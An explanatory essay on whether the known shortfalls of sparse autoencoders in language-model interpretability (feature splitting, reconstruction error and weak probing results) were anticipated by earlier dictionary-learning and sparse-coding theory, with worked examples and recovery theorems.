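# Were the shortfalls of sparse autoencoders anticipated by earlier work on dictionary learning and interpretability?

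## What sparse autoencoders do, what went wrong, and what counts as anticipating it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The idea behind them predates that field and comes from dictionary learning, or sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions such that each data point is a weighted sum of only a few of them.

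Between October 2023 and June 2024, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI scaled SAEs from a one-layer language model to the large commercial models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. By early 2025, optimism about SAEs had faded. They split concepts into pieces that depended on the size of the SAE, left part of the model's activity unexplained, and did worse than simpler tools on practical tasks. Sparse coding was almost thirty years old by then, and SAE researchers had published many of their own doubts along the way, so it is fair to ask how far earlier work had anticipated these problems.

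### Activations, superposition and the hope behind the method

When a language model processes text, each layer turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activation. The list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The simplest way to interpret an activation is to take one entry, or "neuron", at a time and work out what makes it increase, but this usually fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of text polysemantic.

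A year earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, its overlapping neighbours look slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, overlapping features are rarely active together and the interference does little harm.

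Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, in overlapping directions. They did not claim to know how much of this carries over to real models.

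If it does carry over, neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, and the right units are unlabelled directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) stated the resulting hope precisely in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. If each activation is a sparse weighted sum of unknown "ground truth" directions g₁, g₂, …, the aim is to learn a dictionary of directions f₁, f₂, … such that for every g some f nearly equals it. Each feature of the model would then have its own entry in the dictionary.

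Much of the early literature calls the dictionary entries "features" too, which assumes that they capture the concepts they were hoped to capture. Chanin et al. (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call the entries latents instead and keep "feature" for the concept a latent may or may not capture. The distinction matters because most of the problems found later are mismatches between latents and features.

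### The network and its loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. It takes in an activation x and has to give back the same x, by way of a layer that usually has many more units than x has entries. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the activations z of the latents, and a decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b₀) + b)

x̂ = Dz + b₀

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and b₀ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a large sample of activations (8 billion of them in *Towards Monosemanticity*):

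loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the latent activations, and the constant λ sets its weight. Ideally, the loss would penalize L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the loss uses L1 instead.

With the formula as written, the network could cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every z and doubling the length of every column of D. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

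Classical dictionary learning methods take a dictionary and solve a new optimisation problem for each data point to find its sparse code. An SAE instead computes the code in one pass through a fixed encoder. Bricken and colleagues, who call the SAE a "weak dictionary learning algorithm", tried several classical methods first and gave two reasons for abandoning them. The first is that SAEs scale easily to very large datasets. The second is that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, since exact sparse recovery is NP-hard and a layer of a language model is surely not doing that. On the second argument, the encoder's weakness is an advantage.

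A small numerical example shows how the parts fit together. It uses the simpler design of Cunningham and colleagues, which has no b₀ and uses the same directions for the encoder and decoder. Activations have two dimensions, and the dictionary has three latents with directions f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and f₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. Every entry of b is −0.5, and λ is 1. The language model represents the first feature at strength 2 and nothing else, so x = (2, 0).

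- The encoder takes the inner product of x with each direction: 2, −1.2 and −1.2.
- Adding the offsets gives 1.5, −1.7 and −1.7, and ReLU turns these into z = (1.5, 0, 0). One latent is active, so L0 is 1.
- The decoder returns 1.5 × f₁, so x̂ = (1.5, 0).
- The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, the L1 norm is 1.5, and the loss is 1.75.

The penalty helps here by favouring the code that contains only the one feature present. The code (3.2, 1, 1) would rebuild x exactly, because the second and third latents partly cancel the first, but its L1 norm is 5.2. The correct code (2, 0, 0) also rebuilds x exactly, with an L1 norm of only 2. However, the correct code has a loss of 2, which is worse than the 1.75 that the encoder achieved by outputting 1.5 when the true value was 2.

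Adding the second feature at strength 1 changes x to (1.4, 0.8). The inner products are now 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48, and after the offsets only the first latent is nonzero, at 0.9. The second latent is zero even though its feature is present. This is called interference, and it is extreme here because three directions have to share a plane. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller.

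### From natural images to GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues trace this research to a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who applied sparse coding to photographs of natural scenes and treated biological neurons as the sparse factors that explain the images. Interpretability researchers instead treat the activity of artificial neurons as the data and hope to find the sparse factors that explain it. After 1996, several groups tried sparse coding on word embeddings (the vectors that represent words in language software), and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied it to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

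*Toy Models of Superposition* came out in September 2022 and gave the old technique a new purpose. That December, Lee Sharkey and colleagues reported a quick test of it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report for the AI safety company Conjecture. They made artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained SAEs on them. To their "slight surprise", the SAEs recovered the directions, provided λ was neither too large nor too small. The results on a real six-layer language model were less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions, and the team suspected noise in the data, training runs that were too short or dictionaries that were too small.

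Two papers in the autumn of 2023 turned a promising early idea into a research programme. Cunningham and colleagues, supervised by Sharkey, published a study of small open models in September. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, followed on 4 October with a study of a one-layer transformer that had 512 neurons in the layer they studied. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents. They thought the next obstacle was largely one of engineering and scale, which frontier laboratories are good at.

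Researchers scaled SAEs up quickly. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues presented SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Instead of an L1 penalty, this SAE used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

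After the negative results of early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority. By May, *Feature Hedging* (2025) could start from the premise that SAEs "consistently underperform supervised baselines" and look for a cause. Research on SAEs continued. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies whether SAEs trained from different random starting points end up with the same dictionary, a fairly basic question that was still being studied after SAEs had reached ten million latents.

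### Three shortfalls

In feature splitting, a topic that has one latent in a small SAE has several narrower latents in a larger one, and no size is clearly the right one. Chanin et al. identified a worse variant, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead.

Reconstruction error is the part of x that x̂ leaves out. This error stayed large enough to affect the language model's predictions, and researchers could not say what it contained. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* calls it "dark matter", after the mass that astronomers can measure but cannot see.

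An SAE could in principle have both of the other defects and still be useful, so weak results on practical tasks are a separate kind of failure. If latents match concepts that the model uses, a classifier that uses only a few of them (a sparse probe) should be good at tasks such as flagging harmful requests, especially on data unlike its training data. In practice, an ordinary linear probe, a classifier trained on the whole activation, tended to do as well or better.

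### Implied, stated, forecast

People who say that all this was predictable can mean quite different things, and three grades of anticipation keep them apart.

Earlier work *implied* a shortfall if the shortfall follows from results already published, whether or not anyone had drawn that conclusion. It *stated* the shortfall if someone wrote the conclusion down, and *forecast* it if someone gave it a probability before the outcome was known.

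Shrinkage, one contributor to reconstruction error, shows how a problem can stay at the lowest grade for a while. In the worked example, the encoder output 1.5 for a feature of strength 2. This underestimate came from the loss, not from the particular offsets chosen. Suppose a latent points in exactly the right direction and the feature's true strength is a. The loss from outputting z is (a − z)² + λz. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is smaller than λ/2. So even an SAE that minimises its loss perfectly will underestimate the strength of every such feature and drop the faintest ones.

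Anyone who had written down the loss could have done this in two lines. The Conjecture report of December 2022 contains the loss and discusses at length how to tune λ, but it does not warn that the activations would come out too low. Its measure of success would not have revealed the problem either. Sharkey and colleagues matched each true direction to the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged those similarities. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so an SAE could score perfectly while underestimating every activation.

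Sharkey added the missing point in a retrospective comment on Conjecture's report, written after both autumn 2023 papers were out. He expected the L1 penalty to make the coefficients "systematically undershoot". A reader replied that he had thought L1 penalties were "just exactly what you wanted" for sparse reconstruction until he considered a toy case, in which an SAE with one feature reconstructing the number 2 minimizes its loss by outputting 3/2. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, February 2024) traced part of the reconstruction gap to this effect. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, April 2024) proposed a redesign that separates choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. By May, Templeton and colleagues listed shrinkage among their limitations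 as a "well known" problem of L1 penalties.

People who work with L1 penalties probably knew about this problem all along. But under the definitions above, a general remark about L1 penalties makes the shortfall only implied, because someone still has to apply the remark to SAEs. The shortfall counts as stated only when someone attributes it to SAEs, or at least to sparse codes for a neural network's activations.

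The lowest grade is the easiest to abuse because, after the fact, nearly any failure can be derived from published work if one can choose the premises freely. Shrinkage qualifies because it follows in a few steps from the loss function alone. A longer argument deserves much less credit if it relies on assumptions, untested in 2022, about how language models store concepts.

A general warning that the job will be hard does not count as having "stated" a particular failure. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) lists four difficulties in leaving a model as it is and looking for its features afterwards: nobody knows how many features to look for, the directions one finds are not part of the network's visible structure, the computation is enormous (starting from something like millions of neurons by billions of tokens), and the model's training no longer helps to keep features apart.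 Only the first comes near one of the three shortfalls, feature splitting, and it assumes that there is a right number of features to find, whereas feature splitting raises the possibility that there is none.

Forecasts are the rarest kind of anticipation and the most informative, because we can check them against what happened. Most of what looks like a forecast lacks a number. In his retrospective, for example, Sharkey called SAEs "likely to be a pretty central method" for the foreseeable future, while conceding that the future was not very foreseeable. That is a prediction of sorts, but not of disappointment. He made it in the same comment where he discussed shrinkage and said SAE features were "probably too granular", so he saw defects in the method and still expected it to be important.

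### Two cut-off dates

To count as anticipating the shortfalls, work must have come out before a cutoff date, and two dates are plausible. The first is 4 October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared and the scale-up began. The second is 21 May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* demonstrated the method on a commercial model. *Towards Monosemanticity* itself counts as earlier only under the second cutoff.

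The choice of date changes the verdict on feature splitting, because Bricken and colleagues described and named the phenomenon in the paper that opened the scale-up. If the cutoff is October, the case for anticipation has to rest on older dictionary-learning work and on hints such as Conjecture's mismatched dictionaries. By May, the shortfall had been plainly stated. Shrinkage had only been implied by October, but by May it had been stated and remedies had been proposed. The date matters less for reconstruction error as such, since Cunningham and colleagues had measured a gap a few weeks before October. The negative results on practical tasks came after both dates, so earlier work could have forecast them whichever date is used.

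The choice of cutoff date also affects whose knowledge is at issue. With a cutoff of October 2023, the question is what a reader of the sparse coding literature knew that interpretability researchers did not. By May 2024, much of the relevant knowledge came from researchers who had trained SAEs and examined the results, and it would be odd to use problems they had found themselves to fault them for ignoring a literature. A warning from before October 2023 could also have shaped the decision to scale up, whereas one from April 2024 could have done little to change the 34-million-latent SAE that Anthropic presented in May.

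## Three answers to the question and where they part

Researchers mostly agree about what went wrong with SAEs but disagree about how surprising it should have been. Some say the failures were foreseeable from older work, while others found them only by running experiments. A third group thinks SAEs did roughly what such a method can do, and that the mistake was to hope for more. Few people have defended any of these positions in full. Most were explaining a single result, so each position combines arguments from several sources.

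### The failures were foreseeable

The bluntest statement comes from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Classifiers that use SAE latents did poorly on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data, and the paper calls these failures "a predictable consequence of replacing principled sparse inference with a brittle, amortised encoder".

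Their reasoning starts from superposition. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, infinitely many combinations of concept strengths would produce the same activation. We can only identify the right one by assuming that few concepts are active at a time. Researchers in compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that deals with this problem, proved that this assumption is enough under certain conditions to recover the right combination, using methods that solve a new optimisation for every input. An SAE replaces that optimisation with its fixed encoder, which is what "amortised" means here.

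The drawback is that the encoder depends on which concepts occurred together in the training data. Suppose concept 1 sometimes appears with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concept 1 never appears with concept 3. An encoder can do well in training by treating traces of concept 2 as evidence for concept 1, but it will then make errors when concepts 1 and 3 appear together. An optimisation that starts from scratch on each input cannot learn this shortcut.

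Doubts about fast encoders are also much older than SAEs for language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a 2010 paper by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun on training networks to predict sparse codes. Nelson and colleagues note that even when trained on the correct codes, a network needed a specialised recurrent design to predict them well. An SAE encoder is far simpler and is trained without the correct codes.

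However, the experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* do not fit the paper's own phrase very well. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a new optimisation for each input, recovery hardly improved. They concluded that the dictionary was the main problem, so the SAE failed mostly for a different reason from the one that supposedly made its failure predictable.

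Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had a different complaint, about usefulness. On 21 May 2024, the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, he wrote that interpretability would help with safety only if it was competitive in practical applications. People had been saying so for "the better part of a decade", he added, citing work going back to 2016. Researchers therefore had good reason to compare SAEs with simpler tools early on, though this isn't evidence that the comparison would go badly, and Casper himself thought SAEs might well yield useful clues about models.

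Neither argument covers feature splitting. The best source on that is *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, where Dorrell (2026) writes that "dictionary learning cannot help splitting hierarchies" and builds the proof on results from 2008 and 2010. The combined case is that SAEs gave up the conditions that make recovery reliable, that their loss rewards splitting, and that nobody had shown they could beat simpler tools. The ingredients for this case were all available before October 2023. But Barin-Pacela, Nelson, Dorrell and their co-authors were writing in 2026, when the failures were already known. Their papers are evidence that earlier work implied the failures, not that anyone had stated them beforehand.

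### The failures had to be found by experiment

People who ran the tests describe them quite differently. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why the team was giving SAEs a lower priority. They had trained classifiers to detect harmful requests. They expected sparse probes on SAE latents to do no better than ordinary linear probes on familiar data, but thought they might do better on unfamiliar data. Instead, sparse probes that did almost perfectly on familiar data transferred worse to unfamiliar data than linear probes did, "the opposite of what we predicted".

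The team based its prediction on the assumption that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. It expected an SAE to represent each concept with one latent or a small cluster of latents. A probe restricted to a few latents would then find the relevant concepts and have little capacity to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

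Afterwards, Smith and colleagues listed four ways in which this could have failed:

- Harmful intent, as their datasets define it, might not reduce to a few concepts, even for a perfect SAE.
- The SAE might have learned the right concepts, but not cleanly.
- Some of the right concepts might be missing from the dictionary.
- The SAE might represent the accidental patterns just as well as the relevant ones, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

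They guessed that better training might fix the second and third problems, while the first could mean that the method itself is unsuitable. They also wrote that, in general, it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

I think this uncertainty is stronger evidence than the surprise.

If people who had the data could not tell which explanation was right, a reader of older papers could hardly have worked it out in advance. A sceptic can reply that it is possible to doubt a long chain of assumptions without knowing which one will fail.

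Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 datasets. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors explained that they had correctly expected SAE probes to do worse when data were plentiful and balanced, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. They had also expected SAE probes to help where an ordinary probe is hard to train, but this turned out to be wrong. Several early successes disappeared once they tried harder to find a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

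These researchers had therefore foreseen part of the result. They misjudged whether the benefit of using a few meaningful latents would outweigh the lost information. No theorem about recovering features settles that, because the answer depends on the language model, the SAE and the task.

Still, the groups' surprise is evidence only about what they themselves expected. Smith and colleagues say they had invested a lot of energy in SAEs, and a team in that position may not look for reasons to stop. Neither group says that nobody could have anticipated the shortfalls. That claim is an inference from their experience, and a single well-argued warning from before the tests would weaken it.

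### The method never supported the hope

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind update, described the original hopes for SAEs in the discussion that followed it. People wanted SAEs to find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply and, ideally, break the model's activity down completely. Some researchers now think the last two hopes were never reasonable.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led the work on Gated SAEs a year earlier, wrote in the same discussion that he saw SAEs as an unsupervised technique like clustering, not as a way to discover the "true representational directions" of a language model. Clustering groups data points by similarity. A shop might sort its customers into five groups or into fifty narrower ones. Both groupings can be valid, and neither shows how many kinds of customer there really are.

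On this view, we should expect feature splitting when we ask for more groups. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would assign each activation to a single direction, which is nearly the same as clustering activations by direction. With a larger k, an activation can belong to several groups.

Rajamanoharan thought that SAEs share the strengths and weaknesses of other unsupervised methods. They are useful for a first look at a model or a dataset, but they are "hit and miss", and they often leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places that someone has to correct by hand. Once a researcher has a definite hypothesis, a supervised method will probably do better, which would explain why linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

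Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier, largely agreed. He was happy to call SAEs a tool for "fancy clustering" with a loose link to the model's mechanisms, and said he already treated them that way. He accepted that many others did not. Some had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes, and he thought they had good reason to be disappointed. He denied that the probing experiments tested whether SAEs decompose activations well.

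*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) goes further, arguing that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". If so, the latents reflect the SAE's design as well as the model's contents, and it is a mistake to read them as a plain inventory of the model's concepts.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) turned this attitude into a rule about when to use SAEs. In some tasks, the user names a concept at the start and wants to act on it, such as by detecting texts that mention dogs, making a model less sycophantic, or removing its knowledge of biosecurity. The well-known negative results come from tasks of this kind. In other tasks, the user does not know the concept and wants the method to find it.

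Their main example of the second kind is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about a certain topic get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

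Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Researchers have many good ways to detect a concept they can name but few good ways to list candidate concepts, and an SAE produces a list short enough to search. Errors also matter less in discovery than in detection, where every miss is a mistake in the final result. If a latent misses half the headlines it should cover, the researcher can still test the hypothesis it suggests directly on the headlines.

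In 2025 Peng and colleagues wrote that their distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones "cleanly separates" the positive results for SAEs from the negative ones. The distinction is helpful, but they drew it after both kinds of result had come in, and it is less clear-cut than it looks. Finding an unsuspected flaw in a dataset is surely discovery, and SAEs did help there, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple baselines. The later conference version, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, omits "cleanly", and its title no longer includes the advice against acting on known concepts.

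Cunningham and colleagues themselves stated the hope now called unreasonable in one of the founding papers, as the aim of finding a dictionary entry for every true direction. Most of those who now call it unreasonable did so after the negative results. Marks has the best claim to an earlier date. He says that in April 2024 he described a core thesis of his research as the idea that even poor understanding of a model might be enough for safety applications. This idea is a reason to use SAEs modestly, but it is not a prediction that the larger ambition would fail.

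### Where the answers part

These positions are compatible if we apply them to different shortfalls. For example, feature splitting could have been foreseeable even if the probing results were not. To decide which position is right about any one shortfall, we need to answer five questions.

Optimism about SAEs drew some support from proofs that sparse data can determine a single correct dictionary, a property called identifiability. Nelson and colleagues argue that this theory does not cover ordinary SAEs, for several reasons. The theory requires clearly distinct directions and treats opposite directions as alike, but SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions because latents cannot be negative. A nearly linear encoder is also probably too weak to find the solutions the proofs describe.

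The shortfalls are more likely to have been foreseeable if researchers could have seen these mismatches by reading the proofs, rather than having to train an SAE and inspect its dictionary first. The proofs may also guarantee much less than people took from them. Nelson and colleagues note that the older literature asked whether a decomposition was stable, without giving its parts any particular meaning. If they are right, that literature never supported the hope of finding a model's own concepts. A proof that recovery is possible also doesn't establish what an SAE will do. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) presents its negative result as a measurement of the gap between what can be recovered and what an SAE recovers.

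**Does the shortfall follow from the training objective?** Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only while another one is. For example, it cannot contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on every dog, so it has to split or absorb the general concept. If the derivation is short and uses only old results, the shortfall was foreseeable in the same sense as shrinkage. Well before SAEs were applied to language models, Jenatton and colleagues had also studied a form of sparse coding that imposes a tree structure on the dictionary, which suggests that they did not expect the ordinary objective to produce one.

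But a derivation of this kind also supports those who blame the hope. Dorrell argues that splitting reflects the tool, so it is not evidence that language models lack hierarchies. The question therefore separates both camps from the experimenters, but not from each other. The derivation also explains less about the other shortfalls. Dorrell's conditions restrict what an optimal dictionary can leave out, but they do not predict how much a real SAE will miss in a given model, and the objective does not include practical tasks.

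**What had earlier applications shown?** Engineers and scientists used sparse codes for years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. If those codes had regularly lost to simple classifiers trained on the original data, the disappointments of 2025 had a precedent. If they had often won, the DeepMind team's prediction was sensible, and only a new test could have refuted it. The closest precedents would compare sparse codes with the full activations of a trained network, on unfamiliar data. Success on raw images is weaker evidence, since a trained network has already made concepts much easier to read off. Evidence that earlier users valued sparse codes as convenient descriptions, without claiming they were the true ones, would support the third position.

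Those who say the shortfalls were foreseeable need to point to critics who stated or forecast a particular failure, not just critics who asked for baselines. Casper's numerical forecasts of May 2024 are the obvious place to look. We also have to count the critics' wrong predictions, since someone who predicts every possible failure will be right about some of them. If the critics mostly said that nobody had done the tests yet, they were agreeing with the experimenters. And if SAE users were already describing their latents as rough groupings in 2023, the inflated hope was less widespread than it now seems.

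**Would the earlier work have changed what people did?** A lot of work was at stake. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that his team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. There is some evidence that theory can change what a research group works on. According to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a post on the agarriga blog, Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical views about concepts in transformers, and turned to decomposing a model's weights. But Sharkey had worked on SAEs since 2022, so this is not an example of someone reading the older literature and deciding not to start.

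The most useful evidence here would be records of why teams that knew about the warnings went ahead. The experimenters have a good defence if running a test seemed easier than settling the argument, but not if they dismissed a specific objection that turned out to be correct. The warnings might have changed little for Marks, who wanted only rough understanding. They could have mattered more for the field as a whole. Smith and colleagues wrote that the large investment in SAEs was most justified by the hope that they would transform interpretability, and they suspected that the field had overinvested.

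## What dictionary-learning theory guaranteed about recovering features

Mathematicians had been proving theorems about sparse codes for about two decades when researchers began to train SAEs on language models, and much of this work is encouraging. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images*, reviewed whether the sparsest code for a signal is unique and whether an efficient method can find it. They wrote that both questions had been "answered positively and constructively".

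However, those answers assume that the dictionary is known and only the code is unknown. An SAE has to find both, which is much harder and has weaker guarantees.

### Finding the code when the dictionary is known

Suppose an activation x with n entries equals Dz, where the m columns of D are the true feature directions, each of length 1, and the code z lists how strongly each feature is active. Because n is smaller than m, other codes also produce x, and only sparsity can single out the true one. If k features are active, we hope that no other code with k or fewer nonzero entries produces x.

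If the spark of D is greater than 2k, the true code is the only one with at most k nonzero entries that gives x. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns, meaning a set in which one column is a weighted sum of the others. To see why the condition works, suppose two different codes, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same x. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D maps it to zero. Some set of 2k or fewer columns is then linearly dependent, which is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k.

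The three directions in the earlier worked example, (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but three directions in a plane never are. Uniqueness therefore holds only when one feature is active. With two active features, the codes (2, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, −1) both give x = (1.4, 0.8). An SAE would at least exclude the second code, because its latents cannot be negative.

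Computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out. A cruder quantity is much easier to compute. The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions, measured as the absolute value of their cosine similarity. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, proved that a code is the unique sparsest one if

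k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

Under the same condition, minimising the L1 norm finds that code, which seems to support using an L1 penalty. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a condition under which a greedy method, which picks one direction at a time, also finds the code.

### How many active features the theorems cover

Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when many directions share a space. Under the Welch bound (1974), μ is at least √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))). For n = 512, the width of the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, and m = 4,096, which is within the range of dictionary sizes they tried, the bound is 0.041. Since (1 + 1/0.041)/2 is a little over 12, the coherence theorem covers at most 12 active features.

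Even 12 is optimistic, because it assumes the directions are spread as evenly as geometry allows. If the directions were random, the closest pair, out of roughly 8.4 million, would have an overlap of about 0.23, and the theorem would cover only two active features.

The spark condition allows far more active features. In a generic dictionary, any 512 directions are independent and any 513 are dependent, so the spark is 513 and a code with up to 256 active features is unique. But finding that code is NP-hard in general, and the L1 guarantee extends only to 12 active features.

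SAEs for language models operate between these two limits. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 40 active latents on the small model Pythia-160M. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used between 80 and 320 on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The limits below follow from the formulas above, assuming the most favourable coherence possible.

| | Dimensions | Directions | Lowest possible μ | Coherence theorem covers | Generic spark condition covers | L0 used |
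|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 512 | 4,096 | 0.041 | 12 | 256 | – |
| Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues | 768 | 4,096 | 0.033 | 15 | 384 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues | 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.021 | 24 | 1,152 | 80–320 |

Researchers choose the L0 of an SAE, so it does not show how many features a model uses at once. Still, if the true number is near these settings, the coherence theorem does not guarantee that the features can be recovered.

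It would be a mistake to conclude that the theory predicted failure. The coherence theorem has to hold for every possible combination of k features, including the most awkward one, and it judges a dictionary by its single worst pair. Typical cases can be much easier. According to a standard result that Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, quote from compressed sensing, recovery works for many kinds of random dictionary as long as

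n ≥ C k log(m/k)

where C is a constant. If C were 2, for instance, 512 dimensions would be enough for about 60 active features out of 4,096, five times the number that the coherence theorem allows. But a language model has no reason to choose its directions at random. Someone who knew all these results in 2022 could not have used them to show that recovery would succeed, or that it would fail.

### Finding the dictionary as well

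When the dictionary is unknown, the data can at best determine it up to order and scale, and this is what identifiability means here.

Geometry explains how this is possible. If only one feature is active at a time, the data lie on m lines through the origin, and each line gives one feature's direction. With two active features, the data lie on planes, one for each pair that occurs. Two planes that share a feature meet in a line, which is that feature's direction. The same idea works for larger k, with k-dimensional subspaces in place of planes. It requires enough data on each subspace to determine it, and enough different combinations of features for the intersections to isolate every direction.

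In 2006 Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved that the dictionary is unique under certain conditions. As Hillar and Sommer summarise them, the true and learned dictionaries must both have a spark greater than 2k, and every code must have exactly k active features. Every possible set of k features must also occur in at least k + 1 samples, and those samples must have no accidental linear dependencies.

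Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on the learned dictionary. They showed that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the samples are suitable, any method that reconstructs the data perfectly with k-sparse codes must have found the true codes and the true dictionary. This is the classical result closest to the hope behind SAEs, because under these conditions the choice of algorithm doesn't matter and perfect reconstruction with k-sparse codes, which can be measured, proves recovery.

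One limitation is the number of samples. For a given dictionary, Hillar and Sommer's random construction uses k + 1 samples from each possible set of k features. With 4,096 features and k = 3, that comes to about 46 billion samples, several times the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used. With k = 12, it comes to about 6 × 10³⁵. These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer noted that computer experiments seemed to need far less data.

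A more serious limitation is that the result assumes perfect reconstruction. They left noisy data to future work and did not address whether a learning algorithm would ever reconstruct the data perfectly. Most dictionary learning problems are non-convex, so training can settle in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. In 2010, Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass gave conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum of an L1 objective. For dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, they showed that the amount of data required grows only slightly faster than the dimension. This guarantees that training would stay at the true dictionary if it started close enough, but not that it would get there from a random start.

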